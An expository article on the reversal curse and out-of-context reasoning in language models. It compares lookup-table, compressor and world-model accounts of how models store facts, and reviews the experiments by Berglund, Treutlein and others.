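# The reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning as tests of how language models store knowledge

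## What the two tests measure

The reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning are two findings about large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Both concern facts that a model learned in training, but they seem to support opposite conclusions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model that year, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) showed that the older GPT-3.5, after training on distances between known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337", could often identify the place as Paris.

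Most people would find the first task trivial and the second hard without a map. Models' performance doesn't match this pattern, so researchers use the two tests as evidence about how a model stores what it has learned.

### Facts in weights and facts in context

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. Developers split text into tokens (each a word or a piece of a word) and train the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability that the model gives to a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

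p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody enters facts into the model one by one. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", many small adjustments have left something in the weights that makes "Paris" likely there. A person cannot identify what that is simply by looking at the numbers.

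Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a vast collection of text. Finetuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Experimenters rely on finetuning heavily because it lets them choose which fact to add and how to word it, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

A model can also use a fact that it never learned in training if the fact is in the prompt. For example, a user can paste in a sentence about a new film and then ask who directed it, and the model can take the answer from that sentence. Researchers call such a fact "in context" and a fact learned in training "in weights". Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, stress that the reversal curse concerns only facts in weights. Putting a fact into the prompt, or letting the model reason at length about evidence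 already there, therefore does not address the curse.

When Berglund and colleagues put each statement into the prompt, even the smallest version of GPT-3 reversed nearly all of them. So the models can work out "B is A" from "A is B", but they lack a way to do this with a fact stored in their weights during training.

### Why researchers invent their facts

Real facts make poor test material. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son, or whether it ever did, so Berglund and colleagues treat their celebrity experiment as tentative. Newer models usually get the question right, according to an exercise by the online school Zero To Mastery, which gives the study's publication date as a hint to the reason. Once a famous paper has discussed whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, later training text is likely to contain the fact in both orders,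 so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one.

Using an invented person lets experimenters control the order in which a model sees a name and a description. Daphne Barrington, the fictitious director of a fictitious film, appears in no text from before the experiment, so anything a model has learned about her must come from the finetuning data.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They built a dataset from a real hierarchy of animals and objects, then replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". Each wrong answer option was true of some other item in the dataset, so a model could not pick the right answer merely by noticing which words tend to occur in training.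 They also tested the model on their simpler sets of reversals and syllogisms before any finetuning. It scored near chance, which is good evidence that it could not get the answers from pretraining or from the wording of the questions.

In the city experiment, only the label is invented. The model needs its knowledge of real geography to infer Paris from a set of distances, and the experimenters added noise to the distances so that none would match a figure memorised in pretraining.

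Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) value invented facts because they rule out memorised answers, but warn in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that an artificial set-up can also produce failures that would not occur in ordinary use. In their own experiments, models that could not combine two invented facts often managed when one of the two was real. A model may well store a fact differently when it learns it from a short burst of near-identical sentences than when it sees it in many settings during pretraining, so a negative result with invented facts needs more caution than a positive one.

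### The reversal test

The reversal curse occurs when a model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") fails to produce A when given B. The forward direction is the order used in training, and the reverse direction is the opposite order, which appears only at test.

To test for the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues finetuned a model on sentences in which a name comes before a description, such as one introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of her film. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases, all in the same order, to help the model learn the fact and not just one string of words. They then tested the model on new prompts, which either gave the name and required the description (forward) or gave the description and required the name (reverse). The forward prompts serve as a control, because a model that fails in both directions may not have learned the fact.

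They scored the answers in two ways. The first is exact match: does the model, when it always picks its most probable next token, produce the right name? This is a demanding measure, since a model might have picked up a faint association that is too weak to win. The second measure looks for such traces by comparing two probabilities:

P(correct name | description) and P(random name | description)

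The random name comes from the same finetuning data, so the model has seen both names. If training on "A is B" had created even a weak link from B back to A, the model should on average give the correct name a higher probability than the random one. Berglund and colleagues averaged over ten prompts for each name and used two statistical tests to look for a difference. GPT-3 failed on both measures, and Jeon and colleagues found that accuracy on exact answers falls sharply in much the same way in the much newer Qwen-3.5.

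"A is B" is shorthand for a fact in which A stands in some relation R to B. Jeon and colleagues specify that a model trained on such a fact must be tested with the proper inverse of R. In the nonsense dataset, the valid reversal of "gruds are a type of abmes" is "abmes include gruds". Swapping the words would give "abmes are gruds", which a model would be right to reject, since it is like turning "dogs are a type of mammal" into "all mammals are dogs".

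One reason to expect a model to pass is that identity holds in both directions. But next-token prediction rewards a model for matching what people write, true or not. Berglund and colleagues concede that a model could have inferred the reverse fact and still not output it.

"The Reversal Curse" gives a better reason to count the missing reversal as a failure, based on the training objective. People vary the order of their sentences, and a text that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may later refer to "the first woman in space" and then give her name. Seeing a fact in one order is therefore evidence that it will appear in the other. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B". If the probability doesn't rise, the model has missed a pattern that would have helped it predict text.

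### Out-of-context reasoning and its two kinds

Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) is when a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but neither the premises nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasons in context if it writes out that Swift was born in 1989, recalls who won that year, and then answers Camilo José Cela. If it has to answer at once and still names Cela, it has presumably combined the two facts during a forward pass (a single run of the network's calculations from input to next token).

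This is a two-hop question, which a model answers by chaining two facts. The year 1989 is the bridge entity, the unstated item that links them.

A model can produce the same output in different ways. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), the first paper to define out-of-context reasoning (OOCR), illustrates this with an invented chatbot called Pangolin. Suppose a model replies in German to an English question about the weather. It may be following an instruction in the prompt. It may be repeating a training example that matches the prompt exactly. Or it may have learned from one document that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin and from another that Pangolin answers in German, and then received a prompt that mentions only Latent AI. Only the third case is OOCR. An observer who sees only the reply cannot tell the cases apart, so the experimenter has to control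 both the training data and the prompt.

Evans's Nobel question is an example of deductive OOCR because each premise appears somewhere in the training text and the conclusion follows from the premises. Reversing a fact fits the same pattern with a single premise, so Evans describes the reversal curse in his reading list as a basic limitation on OOCR.

Inductive OOCR means inferring a hidden value or rule from many training examples, none of which states it. Treutlein and colleagues define it formally using a hidden value z, such as the identity of City 50337. The training documents D all depend on z, but no single document reveals it. The test questions Q also depend on z but differ in form from the documents in D, so a model can do well on Q only by having learned z. For example, after training only on distances between City 50337 and other cities, the model must answer questions about which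 country the city is in or what people eat there.

The two kinds of OOCR could leave different things in the weights. To answer the Nobel question, a model only needs to store the two premises in a form it can combine when asked. Evans suggests that in the inductive case, part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent its data. The weights would then also hold the conclusion.

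Both readings assume that the model reasoned its way to the answer instead of recalling it from memory. Evans acknowledges in the primer that "often we do not know for sure" which of the two happened. Evans thinks the Taylor Swift answer is probably not memorised, which is plausible but hard to prove for any question about real people.

A model can also take shortcuts other than outright memorisation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues consider a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the correct answer, the United States, because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same texts, or because the United States is a good guess whenever the answer is a country. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped questions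 whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

Such filtering also matters for recent claims of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, attributes many of the earlier successes to memorisation and shortcuts. Greenblatt built a new set of questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop ones correctly without writing out any steps.

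### From an answer to what lies behind it

Neither test looks inside the model. Both draw conclusions about storage from behaviour, and they do so more safely from success than from failure.

If a model answers a question that looks nothing like its training text, and the experimenter has ruled out shortcuts, then its weights must hold information that it can use for more than one kind of question. A model that could only continue sentences about distances could not name a typical food of City 50337. The experimenter still needs a comparison, because a model might say "Paris" whenever a prompt mentions an unknown city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore checked how probable the same answer was when the prompt named a different hidden item. The random name in the reversal test serves the same purpose, which is to check that the model matches the right answer to the right question.

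Failure is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. For example, the model may refuse to answer. GPT-4 may have been finetuned to avoid revealing personal information, and Berglund and colleagues worried that this had lowered its score on questions about celebrities' parents. They repeated the experiment on Llama-1 models, which had no such finetuning, and saw the same imbalance. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, models without the special training often refused to answer, which understated their ability and exaggerated the trained models' advantage.

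Measuring probabilities helps with this difficulty. A model that stores the right name but declines to give it would probably still assign it a higher probability than a random name, so refusal is a poor explanation when the two probabilities are equal. But equal probabilities could mean either that the fact is missing from the weights or that it is stored there and the description fails to retrieve it.

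Two papers give good reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trained a simple classifier to judge answers from a model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of failure by behaviour alone. It counts a fact as stored if the model can complete it in its original Wikipedia passage, and as known only if the model can also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. Most of the 13 models tested were worse at producing answers to reverse questions than to forward ones, but when choosing from a list of options, the models did at least about as well in the reverse direction.

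## Three accounts of what a model stores, and what each predicts

When a model fails to produce a fact, whether the fact is missing or only hard to retrieve depends on how the weights store it. Researchers describe this storage in three main ways. On the lookup-table account, a model stores separate entries, each retrieved by a particular kind of cue. On the compressor account, it stores a short code for its training text, using any regularities that shorten the code. On the world-model account, it stores representations of things and their relations, which it can use to answer many kinds of question.

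Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, and each has good evidence behind it. They are worth separating because they predict different results when a model has to reverse a fact, combine two facts or infer something that no document states.

### The lookup-table account

On this account, a model stores associations. A pattern in the input retrieves an entry, and the entry makes certain next tokens more likely. In a cruder version, the model stores strings of text and returns whichever one matches the prompt. That can't fully explain what models do, since they answer forward questions in wordings that never occurred in training.

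The main evidence comes from inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a model's weights and have almost the same formula as a known kind of artificial memory:

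FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers representing the text up to the current position. Each row of K is a "key", and the corresponding row of V is its "value". The layer measures how well x matches each key, uses f to set negative matches to zero, and adds up the values, each weighted by its key's match.

A shared formula doesn't prove that the rows hold anything meaningful, so Geva and colleagues looked at what activates them. They took a 16-layer model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they had more to do with meaning. One key, for example, responded to passages about television shows.

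The values also matched the keys, but only loosely and only in the upper layers. In those layers, the word that a value made most likely was the word that followed the key's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with about 0.0004% for a random guess.

An entry of this kind works in one direction, because its key matches text the model has already read and its value makes particular continuations more likely. If "Daphne Barrington" activates an entry that makes the title of her film more likely, the title won't necessarily activate an entry that makes her name more likely.

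But "table" is only a loose description. Geva and colleagues found that a typical passage activated hundreds of entries in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's most likely word differed from the top word of every individual entry, so the output was a blend of many entries. Later researchers have kept the basic picture, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still offers "knowledge retrieval module" as one reading of the feed-forward layer.

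Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, criticise the associative view, but they also state it in a form simple enough to calculate with. Each item u has its own vector Φ(u), a list of numbers that reveals nothing about the item's relations to other items. The weights form a matrix W with one term for each stored pair:

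W = Σ Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ, summed over the stored pairs (a, b)

score of b, given a = Φ(a)ᵀ W Φ(b)

If all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the score is 1 for a stored pair and 0 for any other. If the model learns "A is B" and then receives B as the cue, the score of A is Φ(B)ᵀ W Φ(A), which is 0 because B is not on the left of any stored pair. A random name also scores 0. The associative table therefore predicts that the right name will have no advantage over a random one, as Berglund and colleagues found with GPT-3.

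Engineers have since built literal lookup tables into some models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary transformer has no built-in way to look something up and has to "simulate retrieval through computation", for example by using several early layers to recognise a name made of several tokens. Their module, Engram, adds a large table and uses the last few tokens to choose which rows to fetch. A gate (a number between 0 and 1) then scales down rows that don't suit the context. Compared with a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation, the version with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the early layers no longer have to reconstruct stock phrases and names.

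DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash contains such tables, and *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the model depends on them. Setting the tables to zero reduced its accuracy on questions about little-known entities from about 52% to about 16%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

This is strong evidence that a current model relies on particular tokens as cues to retrieve much of its rare knowledge. It doesn't show that a row contains a whole fact. One test question is who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, and the rows for that title may hold something about Anthony Burgess or may only help later layers identify the novel. Either way, the model looks up those rows using the tokens of the title, and it would look up different rows for the tokens of "Anthony Burgess".

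### The compressor account

Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. If a model gives a token probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for that token. That is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and about 10 bits when p is 1/1000.

Arithmetic coding gets very close to this length for whole texts. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and multiplies its width by each symbol's probability in turn. In an example from *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), the letter A has probability 0.45 and narrows the interval to 0–0.45. An I with probability 0.6 then narrows it to 0.09–0.36. The final width equals the probability of the whole text, and specifying a number inside the interval takes about −log₂(width) bits. A receiver with the same model can recover the text from that number by retracing the steps.

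Next-token prediction minimises exactly the total length of the code. Delétang and colleagues therefore say that current training uses a "maximum-compression objective", and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) likewise treats learning to compress well as equivalent to language modelling. The regularities a model learns can apply well beyond its main training material. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mostly on text, compressed fragments of images to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, which was designed for images, and FLAC, which was designed for audio, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3%.

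None of this shows that the weights themselves are a short code, because those figures leave out the size of the model, and the receiver needs the model too. The smallest Llama 2 model compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model's 7 billion weights included, the total was about 14 times the original size.

One gigabyte is an unfair test for a model that learned from far more text. The Llama 2 models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*). That is about 285 tokens per weight for the smallest model, far too many to store word for word. The model must have dropped a lot of detail, found a lot of regularity, or both.

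In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) stressed the detail that a model loses. The essay begins with a Xerox photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. Workers who copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres got a clear copy in which all three rooms measured 14.13. Chiang argues that a chatbot's invented facts are the same sort of error, because the model has kept the gist of its training text and fills the gaps with something plausible.

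The same essay also contains the best argument for a more generous reading. Any compression program could somewhat shorten a file of a million worked sums, but the shortest version would probably be a calculator program, which could also do sums that were never in the file. Chiang doubted that GPT-3 had found such a program, because it got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right and apparently failed to carry the 1. This is good evidence that one early model had not found the short program for arithmetic, but it leaves open which short programs other models find, and for what material.

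### Counting the bits in a reversible fact

For reversal, the saving can be worked out exactly. Take N = 1,000 invented names and 1,000 descriptions, paired one to one, and suppose that a model has already stored both lists. It still has to store which name goes with which description. The first name could go with any of 1,000 descriptions, the second with any of the remaining 999, and so on. That gives 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible pairings, written 1,000!, and singling out the right one takes

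log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits,

or about 8.5 bits per pair.

The same 8,530 bits specify both the description for every name and the name for every description. A model that stores one table from names to descriptions and another from descriptions to names uses about 17,060 bits, although the second table adds no information. A model that stores one table and a rule for using it backwards needs 8,530 + c bits, where c is the length of the rule, so it uses less storage whenever c is below 8,530. One rule can also work for every fact of the same kind, so across a whole training corpus its length should be tiny compared with the number of bits it saves.

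An ideal compressor that sees most facts in both orders should therefore learn to derive one order from the other. It should then also reverse a fact it has seen in only one order, because so many earlier facts followed the rule. This prediction does not hold if every fact appears with the name first, because a single forward table then encodes all of the training text, and a reversal rule would add c bits without saving any.

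The probability measured in the reversal test can also be expressed as the number of bits needed to encode the correct name. Suppose a model has learned "A is B" and then sees "B is A" for the first time. If it assigns equal probability to all 1,000 names, encoding the correct one takes about 10 bits. If it can reverse the fact and assigns the correct name a probability of 0.9, encoding it takes about 0.15 bits. For GPT-3, learning the forward fact did not reduce the number of bits needed.

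Real models are not ideal compressors. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small transformers on many facts in both orders and others in only one. With data like this, storing a general rule for reversing facts should take less space than storing both orders separately. The models learned to reverse facts when each entity was a single symbol, but not when it had a two-token name. Training can evidently miss the saving. It adjusts the weights in small steps, which need not lead to the shortest code.

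Counting bits also leaves out the computation needed to retrieve a fact. A phone book sorted by name contains the owner of every number, but someone who has only the number must read through the whole book to find the owner. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it might store a fact in a compact form that favors neither direction and still be unable to retrieve it in one of them.

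### The world-model account

The best-known evidence for this account comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8×8 grid and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not just memorized games, they trained another copy after removing all games that start with one chosen move out of the four possible openings. This copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

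They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because the network was trained only to predict the next move and built a record of the board to do so.

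*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network further, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to a range of language models.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a world model in ordinary language models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2 and trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places it had not been trained on. For places within New York City, it accounted for only 36%.

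The probe, rather than the model, might have learned the map. If the model stores only each city's country, a probe could place every city in the middle of its country and still score quite well. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right relative position but the wrong absolute position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has learned the geography. Overall, they claim only that models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

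Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that accurate prediction is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. If Connect Four had columns 1,000 discs high and went on until every column was full, a program that picked columns at random and kept no record of the board would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns would rarely be full.

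"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test, which is whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The paper applies it to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turns were legal almost every time, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection. But the model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for treating two routes to the same place alike. When random detours replaced 1% of its turns, the share of routes it completed validly fell from 99% to 69%. A model trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50 and still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were detours. Its more varied training data seems to have mattered a good deal.

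The taxi test resembles the reversal test. A name and a description of the same person are like two routes to one intersection. If a model stores a representation of the person, the name and the description should lead to the same facts, and the description should lead to the name.

In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues set a still stricter test. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very well, and then finetuned it on a little data about the forces acting on the planets. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed from one part of the data to another. They conclude that the model had "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model". *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for this failure unclear and reserves the term "world model" for a causal account of why things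 happen. Reversing or joining facts requires much less. It is enough for a model to represent a person or a year in a way it can use to answer several kinds of question.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe how plain facts might come to be stored this way. In their "geometric memory", training gives related items similar vectors instead of leaving the vectors as arbitrary labels. The score of b given a is Φ(a) · Φ(b), which is high when the two vectors are close.

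Their test uses an artificial network of points with many separate paths leading out from a centre. The model learned all the pairs of neighbouring points. For three-quarters of the paths, it also learned which first step from the centre leads to the path's far end. It then had to name the first step for the remaining paths, which it had seen only as separate pairs. A model that stored the pairs as a lookup table would have to chain up to ten entries, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that such chains are extremely hard to learn. The models did far better than chance even on networks of 50,000 points, and in some cases reached 100% accuracy. Points on the same path had acquired similar vectors, so the model could pick the first step whose vector was closest to that of the far end. This arrangement appeared even when the model trained on neighbouring pairs alone.

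The simplest geometric memory would also be automatically reversible, because Φ(a) · Φ(b) and Φ(b) · Φ(a) are the same number. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to train their large networks on both orders of each pair to avoid the reversal curse. A transformer can evidently treat an item differently as input than as output.

### What each account predicts

The derivations for reversal carry over to the other two tests with a few additions.

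Suppose a model that stores facts in an associative table is asked a two-hop question, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The table has an entry from Swift to 1989 and another from 1989 to Camilo José Cela, but none from Swift to Cela. The model can answer only if it retrieves 1989 and uses it to look up the second entry within one forward pass. Storing both facts doesn't guarantee that it can do this.

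Joining two sets of facts saves a compressor space if the text also states the combined facts. Suppose the text gives the birth years of 1,000 people, spread evenly over a century, names the prizewinner for each year, and also states who won the prize in each person's birth year. Storing the last set of facts in a separate table takes 1,000 × log₂ 100 ≈ 6,640 bits. A rule that joins the first two sets makes that table unnecessary, but if the text never states such combinations, the rule saves nothing. A world model stores each year as a single item linked to both the people born that year and the prizewinner, so it should be able to produce the combined fact whether or not the text states it.

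A lookup table should do worst at inferring a hidden value. No document states that City 50337 is Paris, so the table has no entry to retrieve.

A compressor can save bits by identifying the city. Suppose that there are 10,000 candidate cities and that distances fall into 100 equally likely ranges. A model that hasn't identified the city needs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for each distance. Identifying the city takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, but only once. If noise in the data then leaves four ranges equally likely, each distance takes 2 bits, a saving of 4.6. After three documents, the total saving exceeds the 13.3 bits used to identify the city, and each further document saves another 4.6.

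A world model should place the label on its map wherever the distances fit. It could also name a typical local dish if the label became linked to everything else the model stores about Paris, but a correct location alone would not guarantee that link.

| Account | Reversing a fact | Joining two facts | Inferring an unstated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Fails unless training included the reverse order | Fails unless one entry's output can serve as the next entry's cue | Fails, since there is no entry |
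| Compressor (ideal) | Succeeds if most similar facts appeared in both orders | Succeeds if joined facts were common in the text | Succeeds once enough documents depend on the value |
| World model | Succeeds, since both orders concern the same stored thing | Succeeds, since the bridge entity connects both facts | Succeeds, and the answer serves new kinds of question |

None of the three accounts fits the original findings well. GPT-3's failure to reverse facts supports the lookup-table account, while GPT-3.5's success in identifying hidden cities supports the other two. The compressor account has trouble explaining GPT-3's failure, even though GPT-3 had seen the tested facts in only one order. The models had already been pretrained, and Wang and Sun point out that web-scale text should contain more than enough examples to teach the reversal rule.

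### Where the accounts overlap, and what divides them

Part of the difficulty is that the accounts describe somewhat different things. "Lookup table" describes how a model retrieves information, "compressor" describes what training rewards, and "world model" describes what the stored information is about. All three could be true of one model, each for a different part of its knowledge.

The compressor and world-model accounts are especially easy to combine. Chiang's calculator is a small model of arithmetic, included because it shortens the file. Gurnee and Tegmark also suggest that a language model might arrive at a world model "in the course of compressing the data". But a compressor can work without a world model. Gzip, for example, works largely by finding repeated strings, and Delétang and colleagues show that it can be turned into a text predictor, as can any compression program.

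For arbitrary facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, a list may be as short as any code can get, in which case a good compressor would contain a lookup table. In their work on geometric memory, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that organised vectors emerged even where they were no more compact than a list of pairs, so brevity doesn't explain why they emerged. Ease of learning doesn't explain it either, because on their smallest networks, gradual training could form the list in about two steps, while the organised version took about a hundred.

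What divides the accounts in practice is a handful of questions that experiments can address:

- Does a model store a fact once, or once for each direction? A lookup table needs two entries and a world model needs one. A compressor should need only one if it has learned to reverse.
- Can a model join two facts that it learned from separate documents without writing out the bridge entity?
- Can it infer a value that no document states, and use the result in questions unlike its training text?
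- Does it store what is true, or only which expressions go together? A compressor has reason to store a popular falsehood, and closeness between two vectors can't capture a one-way relation such as that of dogs to mammals.
- When a model can't produce a fact, is the fact missing from the weights or out of reach? The associative matrix shows how the second could happen. After training on "A is B" alone, the score of A given B is zero, yet multiplying W by Φ(B) from the other side gives back Φ(A). The information is in the matrix, but the model never performs that multiplication.

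## Is a fact stored once or once per direction? The reversal experiments

The three accounts differ on whether training a model on "A is B" should help it produce A when it sees B. Berglund and colleagues ran three experiments on this question in 2023. Within weeks, two other groups published closely related results using quite different methods.

### Invented people

For the main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, then sorted the pairs at random into three groups of 30. In one group, every training sentence put the name first. In another, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The remaining 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents. These were not used in the test, but were included to show the model that such facts can occur in either order, in case that helped.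 With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, the training set contained 3,600 short documents.

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros are surprising because guessing at random among the 30 correct names would score about 3.3%. GPT-3 may have done worse because it answered with names from the description-first group, which training had taught it to produce after a description.

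Comparing probabilities gave the same result. Across four model sizes, with three training runs for each, the correct name and a random name both typically had an average log-probability of about −10.5, or roughly 1 in 36,000, and no statistical test detected a difference between them. The correct name was slightly less probable in 11 of the 12 runs, but every run used the same 30 facts, so this could be a quirk of those names.

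The null result doesn't rule out a small reverse association. In the run that came closest to significance, the two average log-probabilities differed by 0.94, a factor of about 2.5 in probability, so a single run could have missed a doubling of the correct name's probability. But forward training made equally improbable names the model's first choice, which probably took a rise of a thousandfold or more. Any reverse association that the test missed was tiny by comparison.

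Berglund and colleagues tried hard to make the failure go away. None of the following helped:

- larger models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, or a different family of models (Llama-1)
- 20 combinations of training settings for the smallest GPT-3 and 12 for the smallest Llama-1
- paraphrases of each fact
- other facts shown in both orders
- more data, with 100 facts per group, 100 paraphrases of each and 40,000 documents in all, after which the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse
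- prompt tuning, a method that leaves the model's weights alone and trains only some extra input placed before the prompt.

### A thousand examples of the rule

Thirty facts in both orders may be too few to teach a model that facts are reversible. In another of the three experiments, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about someone's favourite childhood book and the answer *Charlotte's Web*, and turned each pair into an instruction. One version of the dataset put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of the instruction in use. They then tested whether the model would follow the other 100 instructions.

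All three sizes of Llama-1 got more than 80% of the held-out questions right when the instructions put the question first, but less than 7% when the instructions put the answer first. Some of the correct answers in the second case were probably guesses, because the answers are related in meaning to their questions and a model can sometimes pick a plausible one from those it has seen.

This result is hard to explain on the compressor account. In the answer-first dataset, 1,000 pairs appeared in both orders. By the previous section's count, a rule for deriving one order from the other could save up to about 8,500 bits on 1,000 pairs, though somewhat less here because the questions hint at their answers. The models didn't learn the rule, or at least didn't apply it to the remaining 100 pairs.

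*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an even simpler test that uses arbitrary symbols instead of language. The training data contained every forward pair and half of the backward pairs, and the model was tested on the other half. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction failed completely. Since the task involves no grammar or world knowledge, the failure can't come from difficulty understanding sentences.

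### Real celebrities

The best-known result is also the weakest evidence. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, because a correct answer might be a less famous sibling. It named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs.

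The two percentages cover different sets of pairs. The 33% includes only pairs that GPT-4 had already completed in the forward direction, so the like-for-like comparison is 100% against 33%. But this selection exaggerates the gap because it leaves out any parent whom GPT-4 could link to a child only in reverse. In a note to an online summary, Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 can sometimes name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if prompted differently. They expected more reliable failures with less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

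GPT-4's privacy training could also have lowered its score, especially because the prompt allowed it to answer "I don't know". But that can't explain the same imbalance in the Llama-1 models, and it doesn't apply to the experiments with invented people.

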